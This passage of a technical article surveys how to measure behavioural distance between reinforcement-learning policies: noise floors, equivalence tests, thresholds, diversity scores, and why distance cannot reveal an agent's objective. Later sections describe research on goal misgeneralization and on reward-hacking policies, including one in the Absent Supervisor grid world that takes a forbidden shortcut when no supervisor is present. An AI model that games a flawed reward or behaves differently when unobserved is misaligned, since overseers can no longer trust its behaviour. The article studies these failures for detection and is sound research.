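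With enough episodes, a test will almost always find a difference between two policies trained from different seeds. Suppose the policies have average speeds of 5.00 and 5.01 metres per second, and speed varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 episodes from each policy, the expected gap is 0.14 standard errors, which is far too small to detect. With 100,000 it is 4.5 standard errors, and a test will almost certainly detect it. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, point out that the assumption of no difference eventually fails in practice as the data grow. They also stress the opposite error, in which a test may find no difference because it had too little data.

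A small p-value doesn't imply a large distance either. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of distributions that were all the same distance apart in MMD and drew 50 samples from each distribution. The p-values were smaller for the more concentrated distributions.

### Testing against a threshold

A test can also start from an assumption about the size of the difference:

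| Assumption | Evidence against it supports |
|---|---|
| The distance is zero | The policies differ |
| The distance is at most the threshold | The policies are distinct |
| The distance is at least the threshold | The policies count as the same |

Zhou and colleagues test the assumption in the second row, and Liu and Gandy test the one in the third. Testing the third assumption is called equivalence testing, and drug researchers used it early on to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one.

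If the threshold is 1 and the data are compatible with any distance from 0.8 to 1.3, neither verdict is justified, and the only remedy is to collect more episodes. Zhou and colleagues suggest reading a failure to reject their assumption as "within tolerance", but Liu and Gandy's warning also applies to this reading, because with only a handful of episodes almost any pair of policies would count as within tolerance.

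Shuffling the episodes doesn't work with a threshold above zero. It shows which distances are likely if the policies are identical, but the assumption being tested now allows them to differ by up to the threshold. The cut-off would be too low, so the test could classify policies as distinct even when their difference is within the threshold. Zhou and colleagues instead work out how their estimate would vary if the true distance were exactly at the threshold. For equivalence tests, Liu and Gandy found that a normal approximation can produce too many false verdicts of "the same" when the threshold is small. Their resampling method controls this error but misses more equivalent pairs.

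These tests still need a threshold. Liu and Gandy propose calculating the smallest threshold at which the test would have a chosen chance of success. This makes the threshold depend on the number of episodes, so it reflects how small a difference the data can detect rather than how large a difference matters. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the distance between a known pair. For policies, the natural choice is a pair that ought to count as the same, and the distance between them is called a noise floor.

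### Two halves of one policy's episodes

Sample estimates of a Wasserstein distance are usually positive even when the policies are identical. Suppose we run Coin, the policy that picks one of two charging rooms at random, for two sets of 50 episodes. It might go left 27 times in one set and 23 times in the other. Matching the sets means moving 4 of the 50 episodes to the opposite room, two steps away, so the estimated W1 is 0.16. The average over many repetitions is also about 0.16. With 5,000 episodes in each set, the average falls to about 0.016. The average never reaches zero because a distance can't be negative, so the errors can't cancel out.

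A split-half baseline measures this error directly. It is the distance between two randomly chosen halves of a policy's episodes. If the two halves of Coin's episodes are 0.16 apart, a distance of 0.18 from another policy is little evidence of a difference, while a distance of 1 is strong evidence. The samples must be the same size in both comparisons, because smaller samples give a higher baseline. The baseline also depends on the policy (it is zero for Left, which always goes to the same room), so it makes sense to measure it for both policies.

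Another option is to subtract the floor from the measured distance. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, show that, on average, the result is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds the true distance. But it can be much too low. Suppose two policies' final positions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre and means 1 metre apart, and we have one episode from each. The measured distance averages 1.40 and the floor 1.13, so the difference averages 0.27, although the true W2 is 1. Subtracting the squared distances works better here, because they average 3 and 2, and the difference of 1 equals the true squared distance. This average is exact when the distributions differ only in their means. Under Papp and Sherlock's conditions, it is too high if the other policy varies more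 than the one used for the floor, and too low if it varies less.

In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used split halves to check differences between AI coding agents. They compared 60 pairs of agents. The agents in each pair used different language models in the same software framework, and the shares of tasks they solved were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers used six metrics to describe how each agent worked, such as the number of actions it took and how often it ran tests. The table shows how often two agents, or two halves of one agent's runs, differed significantly.

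| Metrics that differ | Halves of one agent's runs | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

If a difference on one metric were enough to call two agents different, nearly a third of the comparisons between an agent and itself would be false alarms. This is not surprising, since six independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Requiring differences on three metrics almost eliminates the false alarms and still detects nearly all the pairs that really differ. But the metrics only show that the agents differ, and a user would still have to decide whether a difference such as a few extra test runs matters.

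### Neighbouring checkpoints and repeated runs

Comparing checkpoints, which are saved versions of one policy, gives another noise floor. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn a value for each action and choose the highest-valued one. In typical training on Atari games, a single update changed the chosen action in about 10% of states. Late in training on Pong, when performance had stopped changing, the figure was still about 5%. An action-disagreement threshold of 0.04 would therefore count successive versions of the same Pong player as distinct.

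Schaul and colleagues found that most of these changes were not swaps between equivalent actions, such as redundant buttons. Small gaps between action values contributed, since a tiny change in value can then reverse the choice. An average of action probabilities would be less sensitive to such reversals, so this floor applies only to policies that always take the highest-valued action.

Checkpoints saved further apart in training may differ in ways that matter. Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2020), in *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, saved driving policies every 20,000 steps and treated them all as candidates for a varied set. In one case they selected 50 policies from eight training runs, so some runs must have supplied several. Using such widely spaced checkpoints to set a noise floor would treat the variety they were looking for as noise.

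Repeated training runs give a floor that also includes the effects of random starting weights and data order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed moved a language model's benchmark score about twice as much as expected from the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. A split-half baseline would miss this variation, which can be larger than the effect under study. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure of behavioural dependence was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 in three runs with one reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 in three runs with another. The averages differ by 0.06, while the runs with the first reward span 0.18. Tests of which object an agent chooses also need such a floor, but Brown and Young's maze agents had only one seed each.

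Some of the variation between runs is measurement noise, and noise can account for a larger share of the variation when the result is a yes-or-no verdict. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained 30 agents with a memory network on a grid task. Evaluation noise explained 16% of the variance in their final success, but 76% of the variance in whether each run had "acquired" the task. Evaluating the same saved networks again changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found a similar effect when it used a cut-off to label the difficulty of training problems. The sets of labelled problems from two separately trained models had a disagreement of 0.249, while those from two evaluations of one model had a disagreement of 0.202, about 81% as much.

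The right floor depends on the comparison. A floor from split halves shows whether a distance exceeds sampling error, and one from repeated runs shows whether changing the reward had more effect than changing the seed. But repeated runs can't provide the floor for testing whether repeated training finds the same solution, because using them that way assumes that it does.

### A threshold from two ordinary runs

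Fu and colleagues base their threshold on repeated runs. They train two policies without any diversity constraint, measure the distance between them and multiply it by a constant:

δ = c · D(π₀, π₁).

They tried values of c from 1 to 2 and found that 1.2 and 1.4 worked in all their environments. With these values, if the two ordinary runs are 0.010 apart, a new policy must be at least 0.012 or 0.014 from the earlier ones. The rule adapts to the measure's units and to the task, whereas a fixed threshold wouldn't carry over. In their two StarCraft battles, the Wasserstein threshold was ten times as high in the harder battle as in the easier one, while the kernel threshold was half as high.

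The rule assumes that the two ordinary runs count as the same. Fu and colleagues describe them as similar, but their football results suggest that ordinary runs often differ. In the small drill, sets of four ordinary runs had 2.7 passing routes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over three sets. Those figures fit two sets with three routes and one set with two. When four runs use three routes, only one of the six pairs shares a route, and when they use two routes, two or three pairs do. A randomly chosen pair would therefore share a route 22–28% of the time.

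If the two runs happen to use different strategies, the threshold will be larger than a difference that ought to count, and a search could reject new strategies for being too close to old ones. Measuring several pairs of ordinary runs would at least show how much the threshold depends on the choice of pair.

The success of 1.2 and 1.4 is also weak evidence of where "same" ends and "distinct" begins. Fu and colleagues use δ to push policies apart during training, but they count the football strategies by matching passing routes exactly. *Diverse Policies Converge in Reward-free Markov Decision Processe* (2023) recommends a threshold that gives enough diversity while keeping the set of policies easy to obtain. That is sensible advice for a search, but whether a policy is distinct doesn't depend on how easily an algorithm finds it.

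### Three policies and one threshold

Even with an agreed threshold, the number of distinct policies can depend on how one counts, because being closer than the threshold isn't transitive. Suppose policies A and C are each 0.8 from B and 1.5 from each other, and the threshold is 1. Then B, like Coin between Left and Right, counts as the same as A and the same as C, but A and C count as distinct.

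A greedy search goes through the policies in order and keeps each one that is further than the threshold from every policy already kept. Suppose B is within the threshold of both A and C, but A and C are further apart than the threshold. If the search starts with A, it drops B and keeps C, so it finds two distinct policies. If it starts with B, it drops A and C and finds only one.

Clustering methods start with each policy in its own group and keep merging the closest groups. Single linkage measures the distance between two groups by their closest members, and complete linkage by their furthest members. Both stop when no two groups are within the threshold.

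| Method | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, starting from A or C | 2 | Keeps A and C |
| Greedy, starting from B | 1 | Keeps B |
| Single linkage | 1 | Puts all three together |
| Complete linkage | 2 | Puts B with either A or C |

Complete linkage always gives two groups here, but B is 0.8 from both neighbours and could be grouped with either. With real data, sampling noise would determine which.

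The methods' results differ more on longer chains. Suppose ten policies lie on a line, each 0.8 from the next. Single linkage puts them all in one group, although the first and last policies are 7.2 apart. Greedy search keeps four or five policies, depending on the order in which it considers them. Complete linkage finds between five and seven groups, depending on how it breaks ties.

Single linkage suits someone looking for families of behaviour separated by gaps. Complete linkage suits someone who wants any two policies in a group to be interchangeable. Greedy search gives a list of mutually distinct representatives, with every dropped policy close to at least one of them. Its result depends on the order in which it considers the policies, so it is worth repeating the search in several orders and reporting the range.

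One can avoid the threshold by fixing the number of policies instead. Shiroshita and colleagues start from a random policy and repeatedly add the one furthest from its nearest selected neighbour. From 3,926 sufficiently competent driving policies, this method selected 50 with an average distance of 2.90, compared with 1.48 for a random selection. The result depends on the starting policy. When choosing two from A, B and C, starting from A gives a pair 1.5 apart and starting from B gives a pair 0.8 apart. The method also returns 50 policies however many distinct behaviours there are.

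### Mean, minimum and determinant

Researchers often summarise a whole set of policies without deciding whether each pair is distinct. The simplest summary is the mean distance over all pairs, but one outlier can raise it, so Najib and colleagues maximise the minimum distance instead.

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DvD, the determinant measure that Rodriquez and Ghawaly also report. A Gaussian kernel turns each distance d into a similarity k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. For three policies, the determinant is

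1 − k_AB² − k_AC² − k_BC² + 2 k_AB k_AC k_BC.

It is 1 when the policies have no similarity and 0 when any two are identical. The table compares the summaries for four sets of three policies, with ℓ = 1.

| Distances AB, AC, BC | Mean | Minimum | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 2, 10, 10 | 7.3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 0.1, 10, 10 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0, 10, 10 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

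By the mean, a set with two identical policies and an outlier is more than three times as diverse as three evenly spaced policies. The minimum and the determinant both reverse that ranking. The minimum depends only on the closest pair, so it doesn't change when policy C's distance increases from 2 to 10. The determinant rises slightly.

Parker-Holder and colleagues give an example in which maximising the mean pairwise distance leads to duplicates. In a small environment, the five best policies correspond to the corners and centre of a square with sides of 2, and their mean pairwise distance is 1.93. Replacing the central policy with a copy of one of the corner policies raises the mean to 2.05, although the set now has only four different policies and the determinant falls to zero.

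However, a determinant or minimum of zero doesn't show how many policies are duplicates. Both are zero for a hundred policies that include one duplicate pair, and also for a hundred copies of one policy. The Vendi Score is more informative. It is 1.89 for the set in the last row of the table, close to the two different behaviours present.

The determinant and the Vendi Score need no explicit threshold, but the choice of length scale has much the same effect. Raising ℓ to 10 lowers the determinant of the evenly spaced set from 0.95 to 0.001, so those policies count as almost identical. Lowering ℓ to 0.1 raises the determinant of the set with distances of 0.1, 10 and 10 from 0.01 to 0.63, so the two near-duplicates start to count as different.

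## Why a distance between behaviours does not reveal the objective

Suppose we could measure the distance between two policies without any sampling error, and everyone agreed on a threshold. The distance still wouldn't tell us whether the policies have the same objective. The argument has three premises:

1. A behavioural distance depends only on what the policies do in the reference states or environments.
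2. Different objectives can recommend the same behaviour there, so a distance of zero doesn't show that two policies share an objective.
3. One objective can allow many equally good behaviours, so a large distance doesn't show that two policies have different objectives.

No distance threshold can therefore sort policies by objective in every setting. Pairs with different objectives can fall below any threshold, and pairs with the same objective can fall above it. A threshold may still work in a particular setting if someone has chosen the environments and the measure with the relevant objectives in mind.

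The premise that a distance depends only on behaviour holds by construction for almost every measure in the earlier sections. Some encoders also learn from returns, but the researchers chose the reward, and policies that behave the same way receive the same returns under it. Encoders that take a network's parameters as input are a partial exception, because two networks can have different parameters and still behave the same way. But Fraschini and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce actions or state visits, which does not encourage the encoder to preserve such differences.

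### A thousand levels with a coin

Suppose an agent in a simple platform game runs and jumps through each level to reach a coin. The coin is at the right-hand end in 990 of the 1,000 levels and somewhere else in the other 10.

In an example with made-up numbers, one agent aims for the coin and another for the right-hand end of the level. They behave identically in 990 levels and completely differently in the other 10, so the distance between them is 0 in each of the 990 levels and 1 in each of the 10. Two other agents both aim for the coin but time their jumps slightly differently, which gives a distance of 0.05 in every level.

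| Levels used | Different aims | Different jump timing |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The 990 ordinary levels | 0 | 0.05 |
| The 10 levels with a moved coin | 1 | 0.05 |

Across all 1,000 levels, the agents that differ only in style measure as five times as far apart as the agents with different aims. In the levels where the coin was moved, the agents with different aims are farther apart. The two distances would be equal if the coin were moved in 50 of the 1,000 levels, so the ranking depends on how often the test designer moves it.

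With all 1,000 levels, a threshold of 0.03 misclassifies both pairs. With only the 10 moved-coin levels, a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly, but to choose those levels someone must already suspect that an agent might be heading for the right-hand end. If the coin were yellow in every level, the same 10 levels couldn't distinguish an agent that pursues coins from one that pursues yellow objects.

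The result also depends on the measure. If the agents are deterministic, the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is 1 whenever their jumps differ. Both pairs then have a distance of 1 in the moved-coin levels, so no threshold separates them.

### Different objectives, same behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. One of the paper's examples is an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. Even if all the engineer's labels are right, the agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same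 labels in training but different labels on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

They also prove that if training can produce any agent that performs optimally in an ambiguous environment, it can produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof shows only that this is possible and gives no estimate of how often it happens.

The definition is so strict that a single level with a moved coin would remove the ambiguity, because an optimal agent would have to go to the coin there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) deals with the more realistic case in which such levels exist but are rare. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every optimal policy for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal,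 and distinguishing if some optimal policy for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal can then lose at most α in average return. If 10 of 1,000 levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may well end with this policy. When distinguishing levels are rare, the behavioural distance is also small, because averaging over levels shrinks the difference in behaviour as well as the loss of return.

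The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes. In one task, the true goal was to reach a piece of cheese, usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal was to reach that corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the proxy goal was to collect more keys than it needed.

With levels drawn at random, mice in the corner and keys tasks pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this, and in an earlier experiment with a modified coin game, 2% was enough. The mice that failed still earned high returns for the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so their failure was not due to incompetence.

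If fewer than 10% of the training levels are distinguishing, a difference in aims that shows up only in those levels can add at most 0.1 to the average total variation. Differences in style could easily be much larger, since Hussing and colleagues found large differences between runs trained on a single reward.

The study's remedy is to train on the levels with the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best return achievable in that level. In theory, a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret cannot lose much of the true reward by pursuing the proxy goal. In practice, every regret-based method succeeded in the corner task with 1% distinguishing levels, but none was reliable in every setting. When there were no distinguishing levels to sample, a method could succeed only if it could create them by editing other levels. In the keys task, one method with poor regret estimates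 did worse than training on random levels. Calculating regret also requires the true reward, so regret measures success at a known goal, not the distance between two behaviours.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, measure how much a trajectory can reveal about a goal. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If those goals lead to only two observable behaviours, a trajectory reveals at most one bit, however many episodes of practice the agent has had. The uncertainty that remains after someone has watched a trajectory is the sum of two terms:

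H(G|ξ) = H(G|Z) + H(Z|ξ).

Let G be the goal, Z the behaviour it leads to, ξ the trajectory, and H the average uncertainty in bits. H(G|Z) comes from goals that share a behaviour, and H(Z|ξ) from behaviours that can produce the same trajectory. In 50,000 randomly generated one-step problems with five goals and eight actions, at least two goals shared a best action about a third of the time. Of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal, shared actions left 0.14 unresolved on average and random outcomes left 1.69, so shared behaviour was the smaller obstacle in these problems. However, each goal in these problems was a different outcome, whereas if a coin always sits at the right-hand end, reaching the coin and reaching that end are two goals with the same outcome.

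### One objective, many behaviours

The 5 × 5 grid from the earlier comparison has 70 shortest routes from corner to corner, all with the same reward. An agent whose only objective is to reach the far corner has no reason to prefer one of these routes over another, even though the two that follow opposite edges are at the maximum total variation distance from each other.

Training usually stops at a nearly optimal policy, and a task can have many of these even when only one policy is exactly optimal, for example because its route uses slightly less energy than the others. So even if exact ties are rare in real tasks, training can still produce different policies for the same objective.

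*GRAIL* (2026), a study of goal recognition, gives an example of both kinds of overlap, using two goals in a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles. Each goal has several shortest paths, and the agent's habitual path to one goal begins with steps that are equally good for reaching the other. A method based on learned action values could not tell from those steps which goal the agent was pursuing. GRAIL could, because it had learned the agent's habits from ten demonstrations for each goal. Motor style can therefore be evidence about an objective when someone has already recorded which habits go with which goal. A distance between two unlabelled policies doesn't provide that record.

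Mone and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared behaviour embeddings with returns. Their policies balance several rewards, such as the value of a treasure and the time needed to reach it. The policies form a Pareto front, meaning that none is beaten on every reward by another. The researchers used a contrastive encoder to test whether policies with similar returns also behave similarly.

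Two scores, trustworthiness and continuity, are based on each policy's two nearest neighbours. Trustworthiness falls when neighbours in behaviour are far apart in returns, and continuity falls when neighbours in returns are far apart in behaviour. Both are 1 when the neighbours in behaviour and in returns are the same.

| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
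| Submarine, treasures along one curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Running cheetah | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopping robot | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the task with treasures on both sides, one pair of neighbouring policies on the front had very similar returns but very different behaviour, while the pair with the most different returns had the most similar behaviour. A simple hand-made description of the submarine's moves gave similar scores (0.57 and 0.50), so the result is not specific to the encoder.

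For the two robots, behaviour tracked returns closely, which is evidence that a behavioural distance can carry information about how a policy trades off its rewards. All the policies for each robot came from a single training run, so they may have been more alike in style than policies trained separately. Even so, some neighbouring policies on the hopping robot's front looked clearly different. One lunged forward with large, abrupt actions, while the next stayed more upright and moved smoothly. For the cheetah, the researchers could hardly see any difference between the pairs they chose.

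The returns on a Pareto front are a policy's scores under rewards that the designer specified. They don't directly measure what the policy pursues, and Mone and colleagues don't claim that their method can determine whether those rewards are the right ones. Their results are best read as a test of whether similarly successful policies behave similarly, and the hopping robot shows that they don't always.

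### What more environments can resolve

An objective shows in what a policy brings about when circumstances change, so a distance measured over many changed environments can partly reveal it. If the environments covered every relevant change and both agents were competent, a distance of zero would mean the same outcomes everywhere, and hence the same objective. A small distance would not establish this, because a rare environment has little weight in the average. Agents with the same objective could also be a large distance apart, because adding environments doesn't reduce the number of good routes within each one.

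Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what extra environments can show about that reward. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y must be rewarding too, and the distances indicate how its value compares with that of x.

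Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because further experiments can remove it. They prove that an experimenter who could choose any transitions between states could remove it with a small number of environments, which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. With a single environment, the ambiguity is severe. In 10 × 10 mazes where the most valuable square was worth 10, the largest error in even the best estimate from a single maze was more than 5.

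No experiment can remove all ambiguity about the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it in a task that never ends, changes every policy's return in the same way, so the policies keep the same ranking. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

A less obvious change is potential shaping. One assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

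r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount.

For the charger robot, let the potential be 0 in the hall and 10 in either room, with γ = 0.9:

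| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the hall into a room | 0 | 9 |
| Staying in a room | 1 | 0 |
| From a room into the hall | 1 | −9 |

The original reward gives the robot points for being in a room. The shaped reward gives it points for entering, takes points away for leaving and gives none for staying. Left has a return of 9 and Shuttle a return of 4.7 under both rewards, even though the two look like different objectives.

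Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves in a fixed environment. They consider agents that choose better actions more often but give every action some probability. For any such policy π and any choice of one number v(s) per state, the reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a]

produces exactly that policy, where λ sets how random the agent is. With three states, there are three numbers to choose freely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data doesn't help here. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a more general class of state and action spaces, where rewards for events that never happen under the policy also remain undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022)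 includes the same freedom for transitions that no policy can reach.

A second environment can help distinguish the two rewards if the shaped reward is attached to actions and not to where they lead. Suppose a new door makes the action "leave" take the robot straight from one room into the other. Under the original reward, the robot gets 1 whether it stays or leaves. If the shaped reward still gives −9 for leaving, the robot does better by staying, and a change in how often it leaves would separate the two rewards. But if the shaping is recalculated for the new destination, leaving and staying both give 0, and the rewards remain indistinguishable.

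Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify that reward up to a constant if it depends only on the state and action. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the two-environment method fails if a single alternative reward is a shaped version of the original in both environments.

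If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, there is little reason to call them different objectives, so scaling and shaping alone do not make it hopeless to infer an objective. The serious ambiguity is between goals such as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, which lead to different outcomes in untested environments.

### When agents make mistakes

All these results assume that the agent is optimal or departs from optimality by a known rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. A perfectly rational planner picks the best policy for the reward, while other planners may be forgetful, short-sighted or biased.

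For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because one can define a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Suppose an agent runs past a coin that has been moved and continues to the right-hand end. It may want to reach the end and be good at doing so, or it may want the coin but fail to recognise it in an unusual place. The policy is the same in both cases, so no behavioural distance can distinguish between these explanations. Testing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a suitable planner can account for any new behaviour too.

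Preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't reveal the objective either. If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, they fit equally well when the reward's sign is reversed and the planner is altered to pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Describing the altered pair takes only a slightly longer program. Some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as a planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for exactly the actions the agent takes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human biases would need a much longer description.

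Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a person who has one of two goals and uses an interface that achieves the chosen goal 90% of the time. If someone swaps the two outcomes, the person never achieves the chosen goal, but the trajectories still carry 0.9 bits of information about it. An observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal as well as before, but one who doesn't would infer the wrong goal.

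People often agree to some extent when they judge each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they plan, which observation alone cannot supply. Researchers who study trained agents also need such assumptions. Friedl and colleagues count an agent as pursuing the wrong goal only if it is highly capable at that goal in the new situations, and the mouse experiments rely similarly on high proxy returns. These assumptions are reasonable, but they concern competence at a named goal, which a distance between two policies doesn't measure.

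### A reward that separates two policies

An integral probability metric identifies a reward, the one in its class that produces the largest gap in return between the two policies. This reward need not show how the policies' objectives differ, because it only has to separate the policies, and both may perform poorly on it.

With total variation, for example, the reward that separates Coin from Left in Coin's favour gives 1 for going right from the hall and 1 for staying in the right room. Under this reward, Coin has a return of 5 and Left a return of 0. But Right has a return of 10, so an agent maximising this reward would always go right. Coin goes left half the time, so the reward describes its objective poorly.

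The reward that separates the two coin-seeking agents with different jump timing might be given for being in the air at a point where only one of them jumps. This reward accurately captures their difference in style, but neither agent is trying to be in the air there.

Armstrong and Mindermann recount that early methods for inferring rewards also looked for a large gap in return, but compared the observed policy with other policies in general. This is a much better test of a policy's objective, because a reward fails if another policy earns a higher return under it. But many rewards can pass this test in a single environment, and Amin and Singh regard any rule for choosing among them as a heuristic.

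Restricting the class of rewards can make the metric more informative. If the class contains only a reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end, and neither depends on timing, the two agents that jump differently have a distance of zero. The agents with different aims are then far apart in the moved-coin levels. But this requires the designer to supply the candidate objectives, and in the ordinary levels the agents with different aims still have a distance of zero.

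### Improvement and reward hacking at similar distances

When a trained policy moves away from a trusted one, it may have become better at the intended task or started to exploit a flaw in the reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether occupancy distance could separate these cases. They compared three policies in each of four grid worlds:

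- Frozen, a safe policy that stopped learning after its initial training
- Oracle, trained on the true reward
- Hacking, trained on the observed reward, which has a flaw

In Box Moving, for instance, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable.

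The researchers scored each policy by its observed return J minus λ times the divergence D of its occupancy from Frozen's. They then asked whether any positive weight λ would rank Oracle first. Frozen has a divergence of zero from itself, so this requires

J_Oracle − λD_Oracle > J_Frozen and J_Oracle − λD_Oracle > J_Hacking − λD_Hacking.

Suppose the observed returns are 2 for Frozen, 5 for Oracle and 9 for Hacking, and Oracle's divergence from Frozen is 1. Oracle beats Frozen only if the penalty weight λ is below 3. If Hacking's divergence is 2, Oracle beats Hacking only if λ is above 4, so no weight ranks Oracle first. If Hacking's divergence is 4, any weight between 1.33 and 3 ranks Oracle first. The penalty can therefore favour Oracle over both only if Hacking is sufficiently further from Frozen than Oracle is.

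The table shows the percentage of the ten seeds for which some weight worked. The researchers turned learned action values into stochastic policies in two ways. Softmax gives better actions higher probabilities, while the other takes the best action except for 5% of the time, when it chooses at random.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
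|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked for any seed. The results elsewhere depended heavily on how the researchers made the policies random, so the exact percentages reflect that choice as much as the tasks. The test also made it easier for the penalty to succeed by allowing a different weight for each seed.

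These results are compatible with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who only needed their occupancy penalties to produce a policy better than the base policy. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and required the one trained on the true reward to come first. A penalty can produce a modest, safe improvement and still fail this harder test, because a policy that is much better at the intended task may have to differ from the trusted policy as much as one that exploits the reward.

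## Tests built to respond to objectives

Ordinary behavioural distances count every difference in how two policies act, so a difference in style can outweigh a difference in aim. A test of objectives should ignore how each policy reaches an outcome and record what it brings about in situations where outcomes that coincided in training no longer occur together. One can record which outcome a policy chooses, score the policy under many different rewards, or infer a reward from its behaviour and compare that reward with the one inferred for another policy.

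### Choice profiles

Suppose several policies have learned to reach a red cross in a maze. To see what they learned, we can put each one in 100 new mazes that contain a blue cross and a red ring, and record which object it reaches first.

| Policy | Blue cross | Red ring | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 88 | 2 |
| C | 93 | 4 | 3 |

A rate p measured over n episodes has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For the blue cross, this is 0.022 for A, 0.030 for B and 0.026 for C. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which gives 0.037 for A and B and 0.034 for A and C. The rates for A and B differ by 0.85, or 23 standard errors, so the two clearly make different choices. The rates for A and C differ by 0.02, or 0.6 standard errors, which is compatible with no difference but also with a true difference of up to about 0.09.

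A choice profile repeats this test for many pairs of objects. The distance between two profiles can be the total variation between their outcome frequencies, averaged over the pairs. For the single pair above, the distance is 0.85 between A and B and 0.02 between A and C, even if A and C move through the maze completely differently.

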